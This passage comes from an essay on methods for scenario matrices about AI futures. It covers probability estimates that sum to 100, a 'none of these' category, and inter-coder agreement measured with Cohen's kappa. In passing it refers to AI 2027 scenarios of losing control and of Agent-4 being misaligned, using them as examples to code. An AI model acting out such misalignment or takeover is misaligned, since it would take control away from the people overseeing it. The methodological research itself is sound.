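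This rule prevents an obvious error but doesn't make the individual figures right. Researchers have partly tested it, with discouraging results. The Stanford doctors knew that their figures should add up to 100, but the length of the list still changed their answers. The tournament's scenario training also included the rule, but only alongside other advice.

The rule also works only if the possibilities cover everything and don't overlap. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) gives the example of energy scenarios that each set an exact path for the price of electricity. The real price will almost certainly follow none of them, so a probability for any one path means little. One way to try to avoid this problem is to define scenarios by a "high", "medium" or "low" price. The cells of a matrix avoid it if the answers on every axis cover every possibility.

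Even then, the list needs an explicit "none of these" category for futures that the questions don't fit. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would go there if someone were estimating every way people could lose control, because a small committee takes over instead of an AI. The experiments with cars and patients tested this category directly, and people gave it too little probability compared with the sum of its parts.

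The doctors' results suggest listing some of the things "none of these" might contain before giving it a number. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking broad categories into specific possibilities and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. If "none of these" gets five examples and each cell gets only its label, the bias may reverse. They showed that a longer list changes the estimate, but not that it makes the estimate more accurate. A cautious builder could give one group the short list and another the long one, then report both results. For the woman with abdominal pain, the reported range would have been "between 50 and 69 percent".

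### Two people, one matrix

A probability for a cell isn't much use if people disagree about which stories belong in it. Within three weeks, for example, Sammy Martin changed one judgment about how much competition a story needed. Two people should therefore code the scenarios separately, using the same written definitions, and compare their answers question by question.

The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 20 scenarios has a sudden jump, and each says yes to four of them. They agree on two of the yeses and on 14 noes, so they agree on 16 scenarios, or 80 percent. But two people who each said yes to four scenarios at random would agree 68 percent of the time on average. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

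κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two coders agree on most scenarios only because most scenarios have no sudden jump. When at least one coder marks a jump as sudden, they disagree more often than not, so the definition of "sudden" needs revising.

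This rule is also an inference, from research on forecasting rather than coding. *The Scenario Culture* describes SHELF, a procedure for collecting expert judgments in which experts make their estimates independently before they discuss them, so that one confident person can't set everyone else's starting point. Discussion is still worthwhile afterwards. In the tournament, Mellers and colleagues found that people who could see others' forecasts did better than people who worked alone, and that teams who could talk did better still.

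After the discussion, the coders can reword any question that caused trouble and use it to code a fresh batch of scenarios. Recoding the old batch would be a weak test because they have already agreed on the answers. If they still can't agree about a story, the matrix should show both answers. For example, Agent-4's misalignment in *AI 2027* could count as outer or inner.
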